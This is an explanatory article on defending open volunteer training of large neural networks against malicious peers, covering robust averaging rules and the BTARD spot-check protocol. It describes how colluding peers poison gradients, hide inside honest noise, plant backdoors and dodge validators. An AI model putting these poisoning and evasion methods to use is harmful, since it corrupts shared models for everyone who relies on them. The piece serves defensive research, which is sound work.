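# Byzantine tolerance in open volunteer training of large models over the internet

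## What is open volunteer training, and what can a malicious peer do to it?

Open volunteer training means training one large neural network on computers that belong to many unrelated people. Participants connect over the internet, use whatever hardware they own, and can join or leave during training. Each participant is called a *peer*, whether it is a single graphics card (GPU) or a server with several. *Byzantine tolerance* is the ability of a training run to produce a good model even when some peers send wrong work, by accident or on purpose. The name comes from a computer science puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors.

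Large models are normally trained in data centres, where one organisation controls every machine and fast dedicated cables link them. Using volunteers' computers instead is appealing mostly because it could save money. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) puts the cost of the cluster behind the language model GPT-3 at over $250 million, and notes that a hundred thousand desktop computers at $2,500 each would cost the same and have far more raw computing power. That power is hard to use because home connections are slow and home computers drop out, though engineers have made real progress on these problems. The computers' owners are also strangers, and a single one of them can spoil the model for everybody.

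### One training step, and who sends what

A neural network turns input into output with the help of a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training sets those numbers by small corrections. In one step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network (the forward pass) and scores the errors with a single number, the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. The list of these rates is the *gradient*. Moving every weight a little way against its own rate lowers the loss on that batch, so the update is

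new weights = old weights − γ × gradient

where γ, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Practical optimisers rescale the gradient and keep a running memory of earlier ones, but the order of events is the same. A large model takes many thousands of such steps, and each starts from the weights that the last one left.

Under *data parallelism*, every peer holds a copy of the whole model and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The peers then average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. The obvious way to average is to send every gradient to one server. With n peers and a gradient of d numbers, that server receives n × d numbers at every step, and its connection soon becomes the bottleneck.

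Most systems therefore use *all-reduce*, a family of procedures for averaging peers' vectors without a central server. In the butterfly variant, each peer is responsible for averaging one slice of the vector. Suppose there are four peers and a gradient of one million numbers. Each peer cuts its gradient into four slices of 250,000, keeps the slice it is responsible for, and sends each of the other three to the peer responsible for it. It then receives the other peers' three versions of its own slice, averages them with its own version, and sends the result back to them. Each peer sends 1.5 million numbers and receives 1.5 million in total, and for a gradient of this size the total stays under two million in each direction however many peers take part. This limits traffic, but every peer now does two jobs that the others depend on, computing a gradient and averaging a slice for everyone.

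Data parallelism needs peers that can hold the entire model. At four bytes per weight, a model with 7.5 billion weights takes up 30 gigabytes, more than most home graphics cards have, and training needs working memory on top of that. *Pipeline parallelism* splits the model into *stages* of consecutive layers, and each peer holds only one stage. The peer receives the previous stage's intermediate results, called activations, applies its own layers and passes new activations on. After the last stage computes the loss, gradients with respect to the activations travel back along the chain, and each stage uses them to compute the gradient for its own weights.

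These messages are large. Snewin's undated post for the company Pluralis, *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, gives figures for a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. The activations for one text of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) take up 67 megabytes. Sending them to the next stage over a 100-megabit connection takes about five seconds, and a forward pass through all the stages takes about three minutes. Pluralis compresses the activations roughly a hundredfold to make this practical. In its public run, on over 1,700 consumer GPUs, several peers held the same stage and averaged their gradients by butterfly all-reduce, so each pipeline stage also used data parallelism.

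In some runs, a peer can save traffic by training alone for many steps and sending only the total change in its weights, called a *pseudo-gradient*. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from graded attempts at a task, peers can contribute *rollouts*, which are answers the model generates, while someone else computes the gradients.

### From volunteer science to volunteer training

Volunteer computing predates large language models. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move and fold, began in October 2000. Work on BOINC, the software behind most later projects, started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2002. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) reports about 30 volunteer projects with some 700,000 active devices. These projects divide their work into independent units, so no volunteer needs another's result to begin. SETI@home, for example, searched for radio signals from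 other civilisations. According to *SETI@home* (2025), one of its units was 107 seconds of telescope recording in a narrow band of frequencies, and the volunteer's computer returned a list of the signals it had detected.

Wrong answers are fairly easy to catch when work units are independent. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes BOINC's design principle as treating everything except the project's own servers as unreliable, "even maliciously so". The server can send each unit to two unrelated computers and accept the answer if they agree. If they disagree, it sends the unit to a third and continues until enough answers match or it reaches a limit. Honest machines can differ in the last decimal places, so projects set a tolerance or compare only machines of the same type. Doing everything twice halves the useful capacity, so BOINC counts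 how many units in a row a machine has got right and, past a threshold, repeats that machine's work less and less often. Anderson says this reduces checking to a small overhead.

The method relies on agreement between machines, but two machines with the same fault can agree on a wrong result. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 thread on the SETI@home message board about faulty AMD graphics cards that validated one another's wrong results, which then entered the database.

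In training, each peer's work depends on everyone else's. The gradient that a peer computes at step 1,001 depends on the weights after step 1,000, which depend on what every other peer sent. A project can delete a false protein simulation from its database a month later, but by then a false gradient has passed into every copy of the model, and the honest peers have computed all their later gradients from the damaged weights. The organiser must either hope that further training repairs the harm or go back to a saved copy and repeat everything since. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) notes the same difficulty with ordinary breakdowns, since training a single model offers no natural way to "restart" a failed job. A checker can still repeat a peer's assigned work to see whether its answer was right, which is called *recomputation*, because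 the same weights and examples should give very nearly the same gradient. But somebody must still have those weights, and checking every gradient would double the work.

The first systems for volunteer training were designed to handle breakdowns and mostly did not address dishonest peers. Ryabinin and Gusev planned for a pool in which 5 to 20 per cent of computers fail at least once a day. Their project, Learning@home, also produced Hivemind, a software library from 2020 that much of the later work builds on. Hivemind lets peers find one another through a distributed hash table, a shared directory stored on their own machines. It also provides forms of all-reduce that can survive the loss of a participant. Snewin calls Hivemind critical to what Pluralis built, and also credits SWARM, a design for pipelines of unreliable machines.

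Diskin and colleagues used Hivemind to train a Bengali language model, sahajBERT, with 40 volunteers over eight days. The volunteers used 91 devices, of which 15 to 35 were usually active at once, alongside 16 rented cloud machines. To cope with *churn*, peers joining and leaving during training, the run fixed the number of examples per step and let the number of peers vary. Each device added up gradients at its own pace until the group reached the target. Because connections and hardware varied, the peers regularly solved a small optimisation problem to assign each one work that suited its processor and bandwidth, so a machine with a good connection and no GPU could spend its time averaging. A peer that fell behind downloaded the current weights from another peer. The model was small by present standards, at 17 million weights, but it came close to a 560-million-weight model trained in a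 data centre at recognising names (95.5 against 96.5) and did slightly better at classifying news (92.0 against 90.1).

To guard against malicious peers, this run admitted only volunteers on an *allowlist*. Volunteers submitted a username on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and moderators added it to the list. A central server then issued each volunteer a temporary pass, and peers signed their messages with private keys. The signatures proved who had sent a gradient and that nobody had altered it on the way, but not that the gradient was correct, so a volunteer on the list could still have sent a bad gradient with a valid signature.

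### Byzantine peers and their aims

A *Byzantine peer* is one that departs from the protocol in any way, through malice or fault. The definition ignores motive because other peers cannot tell whether a wrong vector came from a saboteur or a failing graphics card. To prove that a defence works, researchers assume something close to the worst case. BTARD, the protocol that Gorbunov and colleagues propose, requires that Byzantine peers make up less than half of the total, but allows them to collude and to know everything except the honest peers' private keys and the inner workings of a shared random-number generator.

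If gradients are combined by a plain average, a single malicious peer can control the result. Suppose the n − 1 honest peers send gradients that add up to S, and the attacker wants the average to be some vector v. It sends n × v − S, which makes the sum n × v and the average v. An attacker who cannot find out S can still send a vector large enough to dominate the average.

The crudest attack a malicious peer can make is to stop the run or ruin the model. This is usually noticeable because the loss jumps, but the jump does not show which peer caused it.

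A malicious peer can also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Unlike a peer trying to ruin the run, this attacker wants training to succeed, so its updates have to look ordinary and the loss has to fall on schedule. A defence that limits how far any one peer can shift the average may therefore do little to stop it, since the attacker can make small changes over a long time.

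Other cheats want credit without doing the work. Volunteer science projects had this problem even when the only reward was a place on a leaderboard. Anderson gives the example of testing numbers for primality, where the answer is usually the same, so a cheat could return that answer every time and collect the credit. The remedy is to require output that depends on intermediate steps of the calculation. In training, Snewin expects peers to send random gradients because these take less computation to produce than real ones. Such a peer may not intend to harm the model, but its noise dilutes the other peers' gradients, and paying contributors money gives more people a reason to cheat.

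Which openings a peer has depends on what the run asks it to do.

| Point of attack | What a malicious peer does | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Updates (gradients or pseudo-gradients) | Sends a false, random or outdated vector | Robust aggregation rules, which replace the plain average; random recomputation (BTARD); scoring each update by its effect on the loss (Gauntlet) |
| Aggregation | Returns a false average for the slice it is in charge of | Digital fingerprints (hashes) that peers publish in advance, and a random test of the average (BTARD) |
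| Activations | Passes altered intermediate results to the next stage | Monitoring of the values that pass between stages (SENTINEL); duplicate computation |
| Rollouts | Submits answers that the assigned model did not generate | Fingerprints of the model's internal values, which a checker recomputes |
| Accusations | Reports an honest peer as a cheat, or vouches for an accomplice | A ban for any accuser whom recomputation proves wrong; random choice of checkers (BTARD) |
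| Identity | Joins under many names (a *Sybil attack*) | Allowlists; a price of entry in computation or money |

The damage differs from row to row. In butterfly all-reduce, b malicious peers out of n control only b/n of the numbers in the vector, but Gorbunov and colleagues point out that within that share they can push the result further than false gradients could under BTARD's robust averaging. False activations are harder to spot than false gradients. A peer that averages gradients has many versions of the same quantity and can look for outliers, but a stage in a single pipeline receives only one set of activations, from one predecessor, and has nothing to compare it with. In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023) consider a malicious stage that sends only zeros, which the next stage processes as if they were honest.

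### Three settings of trust

How much malicious behaviour a training run must withstand depends on who can join and whether there is a trusted party. Sources use words like "open" and "decentralised" for arrangements that differ in both respects.

The Bengali run used *approved participants*. Diskin and colleagues call it an open collaboration, and people could ask to join, but a moderator had to admit them. Approval makes it much harder to join under many names and gives the organiser an identifiable person to exclude. It doesn't protect against an approved volunteer with a faulty graphics card.

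BOINC projects use *open participation with a trusted checker*, meaning that anyone may take part and a server that everybody trusts decides which results count. Much of the research on robust averaging also assumes an honest central server, which collects the gradients. Gauntlet relies on a trusted checker too, in the form of designated scoring nodes (*validators*) that judge each contribution. These defences can be strong, but they fail if the checker is dishonest, and whoever operates it has a good deal of control over the model.

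The hardest setting is *open participation with no trusted party*, where the peers have to check one another and agree on the verdicts. Among the early systems, BTARD comes closest to this because it gives no peer a privileged position. It assumes that a majority of peers are honest and that every peer has access to the full training data, so any peer can repeat another's work. Its core algorithm starts with a predefined list of peers, which can be removed but not added. To admit newcomers during a run, Gorbunov and colleagues add what they call a heuristic. A newcomer must compute gradients honestly over many consecutive steps before its work counts, so an attacker's influence depends on its computing power.

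A run can also admit volunteers before it can adequately check their work. Snewin describes the Pluralis system as *permissionless*, which should mean that anyone who meets the technical requirements can join without an organiser's approval. The same post lists an "authorizer" that admits machines to the run. To check the machines' work, Pluralis had only a "weak form of verification" that checked the integrity of their code, and it left Byzantine-tolerant optimisation for later.

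## Why is a more robust average not enough?

Suppose five peers each send a single-number gradient. Four honest peers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and an attacker sends 100. The mean is 104 / 5 = 20.8. If the attacker sends a million, the mean is about 200,000. Unequal weights do not help. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one attacker can dictate any fixed weighted sum in which its gradient has a nonzero weight. To limit the attacker, a rule has to treat each gradient according to where it lies among the others.

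### Five replacements for the mean

The *coordinate-wise median* handles each number in the gradient separately. If x₁[k] is the k-th number in the first peer's vector, the result is

v[k] = median of x₁[k], x₂[k], …, xₙ[k]

In the example, the median is 1.0 whether the attacker sends 100 or a million. As long as most peers are honest, the median of each number stays within the range of the honest values.

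The *trimmed mean* also works number by number. It drops a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest:

v[k] = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β) × n)

With β = 0.2, the rule drops 0.9 and 100 and returns 1.03. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both rules and points out that resisting attackers is easy if accuracy doesn't matter, because a server that always returned zero would be immune to them but useless.

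*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, selects one peer's entire vector. If the rule has to withstand b attackers among n peers, each vector gets the score

score(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − b − 2 vectors xⱼ closest to xᵢ

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line length, and the lowest score wins. In the example, with b = 1, the rule compares each value with its two nearest neighbours. The two values of 1.0 score 0.01, 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and 100 scores over 19,000, so Krum returns 1.0. Counting only close neighbours prevents a simple trick. If the score covered all the vectors, several attackers could send enormous ones to drag the overall average far away, and an accomplice could send exactly that average and win.

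The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors:

v = the point that minimises ‖v − x₁‖ + ‖v − x₂‖ + … + ‖v − xₙ‖

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the vectors, whereas the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. Without the squares, a distant vector has no more influence on the result than a near one. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median. For longer vectors it has no direct formula, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates it in repeated passes.

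*CenteredClip* comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a guess v and limits how hard any vector can pull on it:

new v = v + (1/n) × sum over all peers of (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

Each vector pulls the guess v towards itself by its distance from v, up to a maximum of τ, the clipping radius. Repeating the formula brings v to a fixed point where the pulls cancel. With τ = 1, the four honest peers pull by 4 − 4v in total and the attacker by 1, so v = 1.25. Starting from zero, the successive guesses are 0.98, 1.20 and 1.24. The attacker has moved the result 0.25 away from the honest average, and could move it no further by sending a million. With a very large τ the rule becomes the mean, and with a very small τ it approaches the geometric median. In training, the previous step's result serves as the first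 guess, and Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass is often enough. Their proof covers only runs with up to 10 per cent Byzantine peers, though they tested the rule with more.

Some of these rules harm training even when every peer is honest. In one of the same paper's experiments, 16 honest peers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before. The median and the geometric median got stuck at 75 per cent accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, because the gradients from rare digits always looked like outliers. CenteredClip and the trimmed mean did not get stuck at that level. Each peer used one example at a time, and larger batches would have made the gradients more alike. But Karimireddy and colleagues warn that language data tends to produce the kind of lopsided gradients that cause this problem.

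### The one-half limit

None of the five rules can withstand an attacker who controls half the peers. Suppose five peers send gradients near 1 and five send gradients near 100. The server cannot determine which group is honest from the vectors alone, because the attackers can send exactly what honest peers with a different task would send. Whatever value the server outputs will be far from at least one group, which could be the honest one, and the attackers can make that distance as large as they like. The same argument applies to any rule that only compares the vectors with one another.

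The original Krum needs slightly more than an honest majority (with b attackers among n peers, n must exceed 2b + 2). *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts it to work with any number of attackers below half. But the guarantees weaken well before that point. For a similar version of Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) derives an error bound with a factor of 6 × (1 + b / (n − 2b)). With 100 peers, that factor is 6.75 for 10 attackers and 153 for 49. The limit is also on the number of peers, so it offers little protection where one person can join under many names.

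### Attacks that look like honest noise

Honest gradients differ because each peer works on different examples, and an aggregation rule has to accept this spread. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed how colluding peers can hide inside it. If 24 of 50 peers are malicious, they can control the median when two honest peers' values fall even further out than their own, which gives their side a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues use a table of the normal distribution to calculate that the attackers can go 1.75 standard deviations from the mean. All 24 then send the same vector, with every number shifted from its mean by that amount. They don't need to see the honest peers' gradients, because they can estimate the mean and the spread from honest work on their own machines.

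The researchers tested this with 51 peers training a model of about a million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The peers sent weights after local training instead of gradients, but the aggregation rules work the same way. Without an attack, accuracy was 59.6 per cent. With a fifth of the peers malicious and a shift of only one standard deviation, that figure fell by 66 per cent under Krum, 45 per cent under the trimmed mean, and 52 per cent under Bulyan, which uses Krum to draw up a shortlist and then trims it.

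The plain mean did best, losing 28 per cent. It averages a small shift with all the honest vectors, whereas Krum may output the attackers' vector unchanged. But the mean is still unsafe, because a single attacker could move it as far as they like by sending an enormous vector.

Small shifts also add up across a long vector. If each of d numbers moves by the same amount s, the whole vector moves by s × √d, which for a billion weights is over 31,000 times s. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean grows with √d unless the noise is unusually well behaved. Other estimators avoid this growth, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that many of them need computation that grows with d², which is far too much for a large model.

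*Inner product manipulation* exploits a different weakness. Most guarantees for robust rules limit the distance between the result and the true gradient, but Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) note in *Fall of Empires* that the loss falls only if the two point broadly the same way, meaning that their inner product (multiply matching numbers and add up) is positive. When the true gradient is short, a vector can be close to it and still point the opposite way. In their example, honest peers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1. It meets its guarantee because an honest peer sent that value, but the update will still push the loss up.

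In the general attack, every attacker sends the honest average multiplied by a negative number. Large multiples work against the median, and small ones work against Krum, which gives identical vectors good scores because there is no distance between them. Xie and colleagues broke both rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 peers, using 12 attackers against the median and 11 against Krum. Those numbers are close to the theoretical limit, and many runs would face fewer attackers. But the attack gets easier as training goes on, since the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise remains. Bigger batches help slowly, because halving the noise takes four times as many examples.

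### Small biases over many steps

An attacker who gains little in one step can repeat the attack at every step. Suppose honest noise moves a weight by about one unit per step in a random direction, and attackers add a steady bias of 0.1, which is too small to stand out at any single step. After 10,000 steps, the random moves have mostly cancelled, leaving a drift of about 100 units, while the bias has added 1,000.

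Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule can prevent this if it looks only at the current step. For any such rule, given enough peers, there are training problems on which the error stays at or above a level proportional to

δ × σ² / μ

however long training lasts. Here δ is the share of Byzantine peers, σ² the variance of honest gradients, and μ a measure of how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The result covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median. CenteredClip is also vulnerable when peers send it raw gradients, and in their experiments it lost accuracy along with the others.

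Their remedy is to have each peer send a running average of its gradients, known as *momentum*:

mₜ = (1 − β) × gₜ + β × mₜ₋₁

where gₜ is the gradient at step t and β is now a number that sets the length of the memory. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients and cuts the variance of honest noise about tenfold. A bias that an attacker repeats at every step does not shrink, so it begins to stick out. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 peers, momentum generally helped every rule. CenteredClip with momentum came close to the accuracy of an unattacked run against both the attacks described above, one with 5 attackers and the other with 11.

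This is probably the best defense that aggregation alone can provide, but it fits an open run badly because newcomers have no history to average and the guarantee assumes that the same peers are Byzantine throughout. If different peers can be Byzantine at each step, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to keep attackers from changing or multiplying their identities.

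Attackers also slow training down. With momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the error after T steps shrinks roughly as √((σ²/T) × (1/n + δ)), where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, n is the number of peers and δ is the fraction who are malicious. With 1,000 peers, a tenth of them malicious, 1/n is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, so recruiting more peers in the same proportions would barely speed up training.

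Later attacks target the remedy. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack that gets around CenteredClip by using the momentum vector the server broadcasts. The paper reports that the attack also works against the geometric median and the trimmed mean, and it proposes an improved defence.

### When honest peers have different data

So far, honest peers have been drawing their examples from the same pool. If each has its own data, a strange gradient might come from an attacker, or from the only peer with text in Icelandic. The server should discard the vector in one case and treasure it in the other, and it cannot tell which case it faces. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turn this into an impossibility result. Let ζ² bound the average squared difference between one honest peer's true gradient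 and the average over all honest peers. Then for any algorithm there are cases in which the squared length of the gradient at the final model, which would be zero at the best model, is at least of order

δ × ζ²

More computation does not lower this floor. The exception is a model with enough weights to fit every peer's data at once, because the honest gradients then all shrink to zero together. Large networks may come close to this, but the proof also requires that the honest peers do not differ too much during training.

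Differences in data also reduce the number of attackers a run can survive. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that the share of attackers must stay below 1 / (2 + B²), where B measures how quickly disagreement among honest peers grows with the size of the overall gradient. This limit is the usual half when B = 0, a third when B = 1, and a sixth when B = 2.

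An attacker can exploit the differences between honest peers without sending anything that looks false. In the *mimic* attack from the bucketing paper, all the malicious peers copy one honest peer, whose data then counts for too much. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits with 5 attackers among 25 peers, giving honest peers different digits. Accuracy was 37 per cent with Krum, 64 with the median, 79 with the geometric median, 92 with CenteredClip and 93 with the plain mean. When every peer had the same mixture of digits, all five stayed above 90. Bucketing, which averages vectors in small random groups before applying the rule, raised accuracy to 91 per cent with the geometric median but only to 53 with Krum. It can also multiply the attackers' share of the inputs, because one bad vector corrupts the average of its whole group.

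The impossibility result does not apply when peers train on shared public data. If every peer draws random examples from the same dataset, honest peers have the same true gradient, so ζ is zero and the floor disappears. Their batch gradients still differ by chance, but these differences average out over time. Gorbunov and colleagues build BTARD on the assumption of shared data, which suits language models trained on public text but rules out volunteers who want to contribute private data. Sharing a dataset also does not stop colluders who hide in batch noise, since Baruch and colleagues designed their attack for peers with identically distributed data.

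### The cost of gathering every vector

Researchers developed most of these rules for a trusted server that receives every peer's full vector. That brings back the bottleneck that all-reduce removes. With n peers and d weights, traffic is O(nd) at the server, compared with O(d) at each peer in all-reduce. For 100 peers and a billion four-byte weights, the server would receive 400 gigabytes per step, while a peer in all-reduce would receive just under 8 gigabytes. Krum also requires a lot of computation because it compares every pair of vectors, which for 100 peers means 4,950 comparisons of a billion numbers each.

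Removing the server is difficult. Gorbunov and colleagues reviewed earlier decentralised methods and found that many have peers exchange full vectors with one another or send redundant copies to several servers, which is too much traffic for home connections. Coordinate-wise rules can be applied to each slice of a vector separately, since they treat each number independently, but Krum, the geometric median and CenteredClip depend on the length of whole vectors. BTARD still splits the work, by running CenteredClip separately on each slice, which keeps traffic close to that of ordinary all-reduce. But a malicious peer in charge of a slice can ignore the rule and send back any result it likes.

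## How does random recomputation catch peers who send false gradients?

BTARD, short for Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce, combines a robust average with spot checks. In every training step, each peer publishes a fingerprint of its gradient. A random draw then picks a few peers to repeat the work of a few others, and the peers ban anyone whose fingerprint does not match the repeated work. In the meantime, the robust average, CenteredClip, limits how far a false gradient can move the result. Since there is no trusted server, the peers must choose the inspectors, carry out the inspections and settle disputes themselves, even though nearly half of them may be dishonest.

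### One step of the protocol

BTARD relies on two common cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A *hash* is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can find a second file with the same hash in any realistic amount of time. A peer that publishes the hash of its gradient therefore commits to that gradient before anyone else sees it. If a peer signs two contradictory messages, such as two different hashes for the same gradient, the others can use the signatures to prove it and ban the peer.

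With n peers and m validators, one step runs as follows, according to Gorbunov and colleagues:

1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch of examples that a public seed determines.
2. It cuts the gradient into n slices and broadcasts a hash of each slice.
3. It sends each slice to the peer in charge of that slice, who compares it with the hash.
4. The peer in charge combines the n versions with CenteredClip, broadcasts a hash of the result, and then sends the result to everyone.
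5. All the peers jointly draw a random number.
6. Using this number, they test whether the averages are correct.
7. The same number selects m validators and m targets. Each validator recomputes one target's gradient, in the time it would otherwise spend on its own gradient for the next step.

The scheme's security depends on this order. The seed in item 1 is a hash of the previous step's random number and the peer's own index, so anyone can work out which examples a peer had to use and repeat the calculation. The seed also prevents peers from choosing their examples. A peer that could choose might try many batches and send the most damaging gradient, and recomputation would confirm that gradient as correct.

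Peers have to publish the hashes of their gradients before the random draw picks whose work will be recomputed. If they knew the targets in advance, a dishonest peer could work honestly in the steps when it would be checked and cheat safely in the others. The hashes also prevent a peer from sending a false slice of its gradient to be averaged and then showing the true one to a validator.

The peers make the draw together, because a single peer in charge could spare its friends from being checked. Each peer picks a random string and broadcasts one hash of the string combined with its identifier and some long random filler. Once all the hashes have arrived, the peers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one peer picks its string honestly. Without the hashes, the last peer to reveal could choose a string that produced whatever result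 it wanted. The identifier prevents a peer from copying someone else's hash, and the filler prevents anyone from guessing a string by hashing every possibility. The last peer to reveal still learns the result slightly early and could quit to force a new draw, so the others ban any peer that does this and start again without it.

### Testing an average without its inputs

The average for a slice is hard to check because only the peer that computes it has all n versions of the slice, and sending them to every peer would take far too much traffic.

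The test works because the pulls on the correct result add up to zero after clipping. In the earlier example with τ = 1, four honest peers sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, the attacker sent 100, and the result was 1.25. The honest pulls are −0.25, −0.15, −0.35 and −0.25, which add up to −1. Clipping reduces the attacker's pull from 98.75 to 1, so the total is zero. If the peer in charge returned 3 instead, all four honest pulls would be clipped to −1 and the attacker's would still be clipped to 1, so the total would be −3.

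Each peer can calculate its own pull, because it knows the slice it sent and the result it got back. But a pull on a long slice is itself a long vector, too large to broadcast. So the peers use the joint random number to generate a random direction z, and peer i broadcasts only the inner product

sᵢ = ⟨z, (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)⟩

where xᵢ is its slice and v the result. If v is correct, the numbers s₁ to sₙ add up to zero. If v is wrong, the pulls add up to some other vector e, and the broadcast numbers add up to ⟨z, e⟩. This is zero only if e lies exactly at right angles to z, which has probability zero for a random z.

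The peer in charge of a slice must publish the hash of its result before anyone knows z, because a cheat who knew z could choose a false result that passes the test. For example, if the slice has two numbers and z will be (1, −1), the cheat can pick a result for which the pulls add up to (5, 5), and the test gives 5 − 5 = 0. A working test also has to allow some tolerance, because CenteredClip stops after a finite number of passes and in practice the sum is never exactly zero, even when everyone is honest.

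Two colluding peers can still get past this test. The peer in charge of a slice returns a false average, and its accomplice broadcasts a false s that brings the sum back to zero. The peer in charge holds the slice in question, so it should report the false s, but it keeps quiet. A validator can expose both peers by recomputing the accomplice's gradient from the public seed and working out what s should have been. It then accuses the accomplice of lying and the peer in charge of covering up.

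Such a pair could do a lot of damage before a validator happens to check them, so there is also a limit on distance. Each peer broadcasts how far its slice lies from the result, and if more than half report a distance above a set threshold, everyone reruns the calculation for that slice. This takes a lot of extra work, but Gorbunov and colleagues prove that it seldom happens by accident. When at least 170 peers compute gradients and all of them are honest, the chance of a rerun at each step is at most about three divided by the number of those peers, or 1.5 per cent for 200 peers.

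### Traffic per peer

BTARD requires O(d + n²) traffic per peer, where d is the number of weights. The d term comes from exchanging the slices. This takes the same traffic as in ordinary butterfly all-reduce, which is 2d(n − 1)/n numbers, or just under 2d.

The n² comes from the broadcasts. Each peer broadcasts a hash, an inner product and a distance for every slice, so it sends a small multiple of n short messages. With n peers broadcasting, each peer receives a small multiple of n² messages. Relaying them adds only a constant factor, because each peer in GossipSub, the broadcast system, passes a message to a fixed number of neighbours.

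For 100 peers and a billion weights, with 32-byte hashes and 4-byte numbers, the broadcasts total about 400 kilobytes per step before relaying, compared with nearly 8 gigabytes of slices. Their size would start to matter only with thousands of peers.

### Accusations and bans

Validators can lie too, so when one accuses a peer of sending a false gradient, every peer recomputes that gradient and compares it with the published hash. They ban the accused peer if the gradient was false and the accuser if it was correct. They don't need to vote, since they all apply the same calculation to the same public messages. Each accusation interrupts the whole run but removes at least one Byzantine peer, so seven attackers can cause at most seven such interruptions.

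A malicious validator can also approve an accomplice's gradient without checking it, and BTARD has no penalty for this. It protects against this by choosing validators in a random draw that nobody controls, so attackers cannot arrange to check one another.

Some offences leave no public evidence. If peer A never sends peer B its slice, B knows this but cannot prove it. The ELIMINATE procedure handles these cases by letting any peer remove any other, but the peer that does so must leave too. Peers process these requests in a fixed order at the end of the step, after the accusations, and ignore requests involving a peer they have already banned. An attacker can therefore use this procedure to remove at most one honest peer.

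Attackers who use ELIMINATE against honest peers reduce their own share of the run. If one of seven attackers among 16 peers does this, six attackers remain among 14 peers, and their share falls from 43.8 to 42.9 per cent. If all seven do it, only two honest peers remain. The average is then safe, but the run has lost 14 of its 16 peers, which an attacker who only wants to delay the project might accept. An ordinary network failure can also look like a refusal to send data.

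### How long an attacker lasts

A simplified model, which is not from the BTARD paper, gives an idea of how fast the draws find attackers. Suppose there are nine honest peers, seven attackers who send false gradients at every step, and one validator. The draw picks the validator and the target uniformly, and an honest validator always recognises a false gradient. A ban requires an honest validator and a malicious target, so its probability in the first step is

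(9/16) × (7/15) = 0.26

and the first ban comes after 3.8 steps on average. Later bans take longer because there are fewer attackers to find. With a attackers left, the average wait is (9 + a)(8 + a) / (9a) steps, which rises to 10 steps for the last one. Adding up the seven waits gives about 37 steps.

In experiments with these numbers of peers, Gorbunov and colleagues report that the bans were usually complete within 150 steps, which is consistent with an average of 37 steps but is a weak test of it. Their experiment with 64 machines is a better test. For 33 honest peers, 31 attackers and four validators, the model predicts about 50 steps, but the real bans took 100 to 150. The model doesn't account for validators sending no gradient of their own for a step, but accounting for this adds only a few steps. Its figures are therefore best treated as optimistic by a factor of two or three.

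An attacker can survive longer by striking less often. If all seven attackers strike together at intervals and work honestly in between, the waits grow in proportion:

| Attackers strike | Average wait for first ban | Average wait for all seven bans |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 4 steps | 37 steps |
| Every 10th step | 38 steps | 370 steps |
| Every 100th step | 380 steps | 3,700 steps |
| Every 1,000th step | 3,800 steps | 37,000 steps |

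The image-recognition experiments lasted 25,000 steps, so the attackers who strike least often would probably not all have been caught by the end. But striking less often does not let them do more damage, because in every row the seven attackers send about 124 false gradients altogether before the last ban, and spreading them out gives the model time to recover. When Gorbunov and colleagues tested attackers who struck at every tenth step, the attack lasted ten times as long and did less damage at its peak.

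Spot checks are a poor defence against an attacker who needs to cheat only once, because at the start, the chance that an honest validator checks a given attacker in a given step is (9/16) × (1/15), or less than 4 per cent.

The number of validators also has to grow with the run. With n peers and m validators, an attacker can send roughly n/m false gradients before an honest validator checks it, or somewhat more if many validators are accomplices. With one validator, that is a couple of dozen false gradients in a run of 16 peers and more than a thousand in a run of 1,000. To keep this number low as it grows, a run has to spend a fixed share of its computing power on checking.

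### The convergence proof

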